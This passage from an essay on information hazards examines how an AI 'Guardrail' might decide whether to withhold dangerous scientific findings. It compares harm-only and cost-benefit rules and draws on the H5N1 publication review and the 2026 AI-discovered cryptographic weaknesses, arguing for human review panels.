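| Period that H covers | Probability if withheld | Added by attackers | Removed by defenders | Change in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0 | +0.69 | Withhold |
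| Ten years | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.00005 | −0.36 | Release |

Designers therefore have to choose the period as carefully as the event. If the figures are right, the longer period gives the better decision here because it includes the later protection. But that protection is less certain than the early danger. If the vaccine had only a one-in-ten chance of working, defenders would reduce the probability of the event by 0.000005 on average. The log-odds would then rise by 0.14 over ten years, and the Guardrail would withhold the answer.

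Telling vaccine makers two years before everyone else might be better still. If this reduced the help to attackers from 0.00002 to 0.000004, the ten-year risk would fall to 0.000054. The release rule does not include this option, because it compares only releasing an answer with abstaining.

### Weighing benefits against harm

A benefit that does not change the probability of H has no effect on the Guardrail's decision. Suppose the mechanism is no use for a vaccine but lets doctors choose better drugs and save 2,000 patients. A cost-benefit rule, which compares expected benefit with expected harm, would count those patients. The table compares this finding with one that only satisfies someone's curiosity and slightly raises the risk of a more common disaster. Either disaster would kill a million people.

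| | Better treatment | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of H if withheld | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Probability of H if released | 0.00012 | 0.0105 |
| Expected deaths added | 20 | 500 |
| Other lives saved | 2,000 | 0 |
| Guardrail's decision with α = 0.1 | Withhold | Release |
| Cost-benefit decision | Release | Withhold |

Given these numbers, the cost-benefit rule does better in both cases. It gives equal weight to a death from a withheld treatment and a death from an attack. It could also fit into the existing design without changing the Predictor, since Bengio and colleagues allow the surrounding code to apply explicit criteria, which people can audit, to predicted consequences.

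The harm-only rule has the advantage that people need to agree only on what to prevent. A rule that weighs harms against benefits requires them to value every effect a finding might have, and researchers who want an answer can nearly always name a benefit. Those researchers may also receive most of the benefit while strangers bear the risk.

Weighing a finding's benefits against its harms is unreliable when the possible harm is much larger than the benefit. If the epidemic would kill 100 million people instead of one million, the treatment finding would add 2,000 expected deaths, as many as the lives it saves. The decision then depends on how deadly the epidemic would be, and perhaps nobody knows that to within a factor of 100.

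Withholding a finding also keeps open the option of publishing it later, whereas publication is irreversible. Suppose the epidemic is equally likely to kill one million or 500 million people, and a year of study would show which. Publishing now would save 2,000 patients but add 5,010 expected deaths. Withholding the finding forever would save no one and add no deaths. If reviewers waited a year and then published only if the lower figure was right, they would lose 200 of the 2,000 patients to the delay but still save 890 lives on average, after subtracting the expected deaths. Waiting is best in this example only because someone uses the year to study the likely death toll.

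I would not use either rule to make the final decision in a serious case. A limit on added harm is good for flagging dangerous answers quickly. Bengio and colleagues note that an abstention can trigger a fallback procedure, and that procedure could be a review by people who also consider the benefits.

### The influenza papers of 2011 and 2012

A similar review followed two studies of whether H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible through the air between mammals, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin. H5N1 had rarely infected people, but more than half of the patients with confirmed infections had died.

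The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, examined both papers before publication. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit details that would let others repeat the work. Its members feared that misuse could cause an unusually large catastrophe. They also wanted the government to arrange access to the full results for people who needed them to protect public health.

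In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and supported publishing both, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The majority concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse. New evidence also suggested that knowledge of particular mutations could improve global monitoring of flu strains, and the board thought that pandemic preparation depended on countries sharing information freely. A month earlier, experts at a World Health Organization meeting had concluded that a restricted-access system would be hard to set up quickly.

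The Guardrail's decision in this case would depend heavily on how the designers defined H. Better monitoring mainly protects against strains that arise in nature, so its benefit would be mostly excluded if H meant a deliberate attack but fully included if H meant any H5N1 pandemic. Suppose publication raises the chance of an attack from 0.0001 to 0.00012 but lowers the chance of a natural pandemic from 0.01 to 0.0098. Under the narrow definition, the log-odds of H rise by 0.18 and the Guardrail withholds the papers. Under the broad definition, the log-odds fall slightly and the Guardrail releases them.

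The board weighed benefits against harm both times, and the 12-to-6 vote shows how much experts can disagree about the same paper. Nobody is known to have misused the papers since. That is weak evidence that the board was right, because even a reckless decision about a rare danger usually doesn't lead to disaster.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) uses the H5N1 case to argue that existing security arrangements in biology are poorly suited to dangerous information. It recommends trying to foresee hazards before research begins, considering how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. The first recommendation is hard to apply to a theory sampler because nobody knows in advance which mechanism it will find. The last would favour telling vaccine makers first in the example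 above.

Another of their cases, a reported new type of botulinum toxin, shows a drawback of secrecy. In 2013 its discoverers withheld its genetic sequence because they believed that no existing antitoxin worked against it. Other scientists later ran tests and found that one did. Wider access might have corrected the mistake sooner. A Guardrail that withholds a finding also withholds it from people who could show that it is less dangerous than it looks.

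### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Cryptography protects messages and payments by relying on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

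Officials had already begun to warn defenders. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) urged operators of the country's most sensitive government networks to move to post-quantum methods faster, calling the discoveries and the prospect of quantum computers together a "significant threat". The same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but also saw no immediate threat.

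Attackers would have a large head start if the companies published a working method. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, so those adversaries could immediately try the method on what they have stored. Defenders need much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. A presidential order from June 2026 sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important US government systems, and gives agencies until 2035 to finish.

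Most defenders can also protect themselves without knowing how the attack works, because replacement encryption already exists. In the influenza case, by contrast, the people monitoring new strains wanted some of the same details that worried the board. Both rules therefore support warning the public about the cryptographic attack while withholding its methods. The case for secrecy outlasts the switch to new systems, since stored messages may stay sensitive for years.

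Secrecy still had drawbacks. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of apparently mixed messages in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply and cybersecurity shares soared. The warning may also have encouraged attackers by revealing that there was something to find. Officials could hardly have avoided this, as few organisations would replace working systems at great expense without being told why.

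Anthropic had published other results that carried less immediate risk. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. In November the company published theoretical results on lattice cryptography, one basis of the post-quantum standards, after showing them to outside cryptographers and the government. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such flaws, because the world is still choosing its new cryptographic methods. If researchers find a flaw in a method before anyone depends on it, defenders can still choose a different method.

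*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports coordinating with security agencies and disclosing findings carefully, especially when defenders need time to respond. But she argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and that people learn to trust cryptography by trying openly to break it. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field's continued growth.

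Goldwasser's distinction matters for the Scientist AI, which can keep studying a mechanism after the Guardrail withholds it. Its designers could use what they learn to prepare a defence. The objection is that the research could be stolen. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the US administration asked AI companies to pause this work, and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal it. Goldwasser's argument is strongest if adversaries would soon make the discoveries anyway, and weaker if stealing them would be the quickest way to get them.

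### How soon others will find the same thing

Withholding a finding protects people only until someone else discovers it. Suppose a hostile group would have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year if it knew a certain method, and defenders need five years to replace the vulnerable systems. If the developer publishes the method now, the total risk over those five years is about 5 per cent. If the developer keeps it secret but warns defenders, the risk depends on how likely the group is to have found the method itself by the end of each year.

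| Yearly chance of independent discovery | Five-year risk if published | Five-year risk if withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 5% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 5% | 3.9% |

Withholding a finding prevents much less harm when others are likely to rediscover it. But warning defenders becomes more important, because otherwise they may not start replacing their systems until after an attack.

The 2026 discoveries suggest that rediscovery could be quick. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, although it is unclear from their joint statement whether these were the same weaknesses. VandeHei adds that Google also reported unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics, though to a lesser extent. A theory sampler's findings might be even easier to reproduce, since two accurate systems with similar data and priors should give similar weights to the same mechanism. If the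 outbreak records were public, another laboratory could find the mechanism by asking the same question.

The Guardrail can in principle account for the chance that someone else publishes, because its forecast after an abstention should include it. But this can lead several developers to release a finding that would have stayed secret if they had all abstained. Suppose ten developers find the same mechanism, and each one's Guardrail forecasts that the others will release it. Each Guardrail then calculates that its own answer adds almost nothing to the risk, so all ten developers release the mechanism.

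If ten developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a hazardous mechanism is safe to publish, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse, and argue that a member of such a group should be more reluctant to act alone than its own judgement suggests. Developers could reduce the danger by consulting one another, but each consultation also tells more people about the hazard.

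Bostrom accepts that more knowledge may be good on average but harmful in particular cases, and he offers no simple rule of secrecy or openness. He points out that a country's military research can strengthen its enemies when the results leak, and that a larger technological lead may make leaks more frequent. A country that is far ahead might therefore sometimes be safer if it slowed down, though in other situations research helps a country catch up or stay ahead. He also suggests that the best reason for a strict commitment to openness may be that exceptions would weaken valuable habits of seeking and reporting the truth.

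That concern applies strongly to a system that people consult because it is honest. Abstaining openly damages those habits less than giving a false answer does, but frequent unexplained abstentions could still teach researchers to distrust or avoid the system.

### Who should decide

The system must make most release decisions, because no panel could read millions of answers. It can apply the same limit to everyone and respond immediately. But people choose H and α, so the system cannot determine whether those choices are reasonable. It also has no independent way to detect when its forecast of harm is badly wrong.

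The developer knows the system best and can restrict access quickly, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. But it may release too much, because a striking discovery brings prestige and frequent refusals drive customers away, or withhold too much, because it fears lawsuits or bad publicity.

A public body can consider people who are neither customers nor shareholders. In the United States, the NSA has the expertise to assess cryptographic discoveries, and VandeHei considers it the only federal agency able to test the most advanced models in this way. But the NSA gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting US systems, and a weakness that other countries have not fixed could help it gather that intelligence. It therefore has some reason to favour secrecy even when publication would make people safer.

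*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 7 December the NSA was considering rules that could require security clearances and let the agency see findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly paused some of their work. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that the agency might limit how commercial users can search for weaknesses with AI. Clearances would reduce the number of people who could leak a dangerous method, but they would exclude many academics and foreign researchers who might find a mistake or a better defence.

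VandeHei approves of the government's involvement but compares its hidden scrutiny of unreleased models to a "secret regulatory regime". The influenza board worked more openly. It explained its reasons, so other scientists could dispute them, and it changed its advice when the papers and evidence changed. But its advice was not binding, and the board could not represent other countries. The Dutch government separately required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to a journal abroad.

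For a Scientist AI, it would be sensible for the Guardrail to withhold a dangerous answer at first and for the developer to then refer serious cases to a public panel that includes people outside the security services. The panel could publish its general criteria and the number of findings it withholds, without revealing the findings. It should set a date to reconsider each decision, because a new vaccine or an independent discovery can remove the reason for secrecy.

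Such a panel would have to work much faster than the influenza board, whose second recommendation came more than three months after its first. Patients in an outbreak may not be able to wait that long. If advice about which drugs to use did not reveal the mechanism, the panel could give it to doctors quickly and take longer to decide who should see the explanation.
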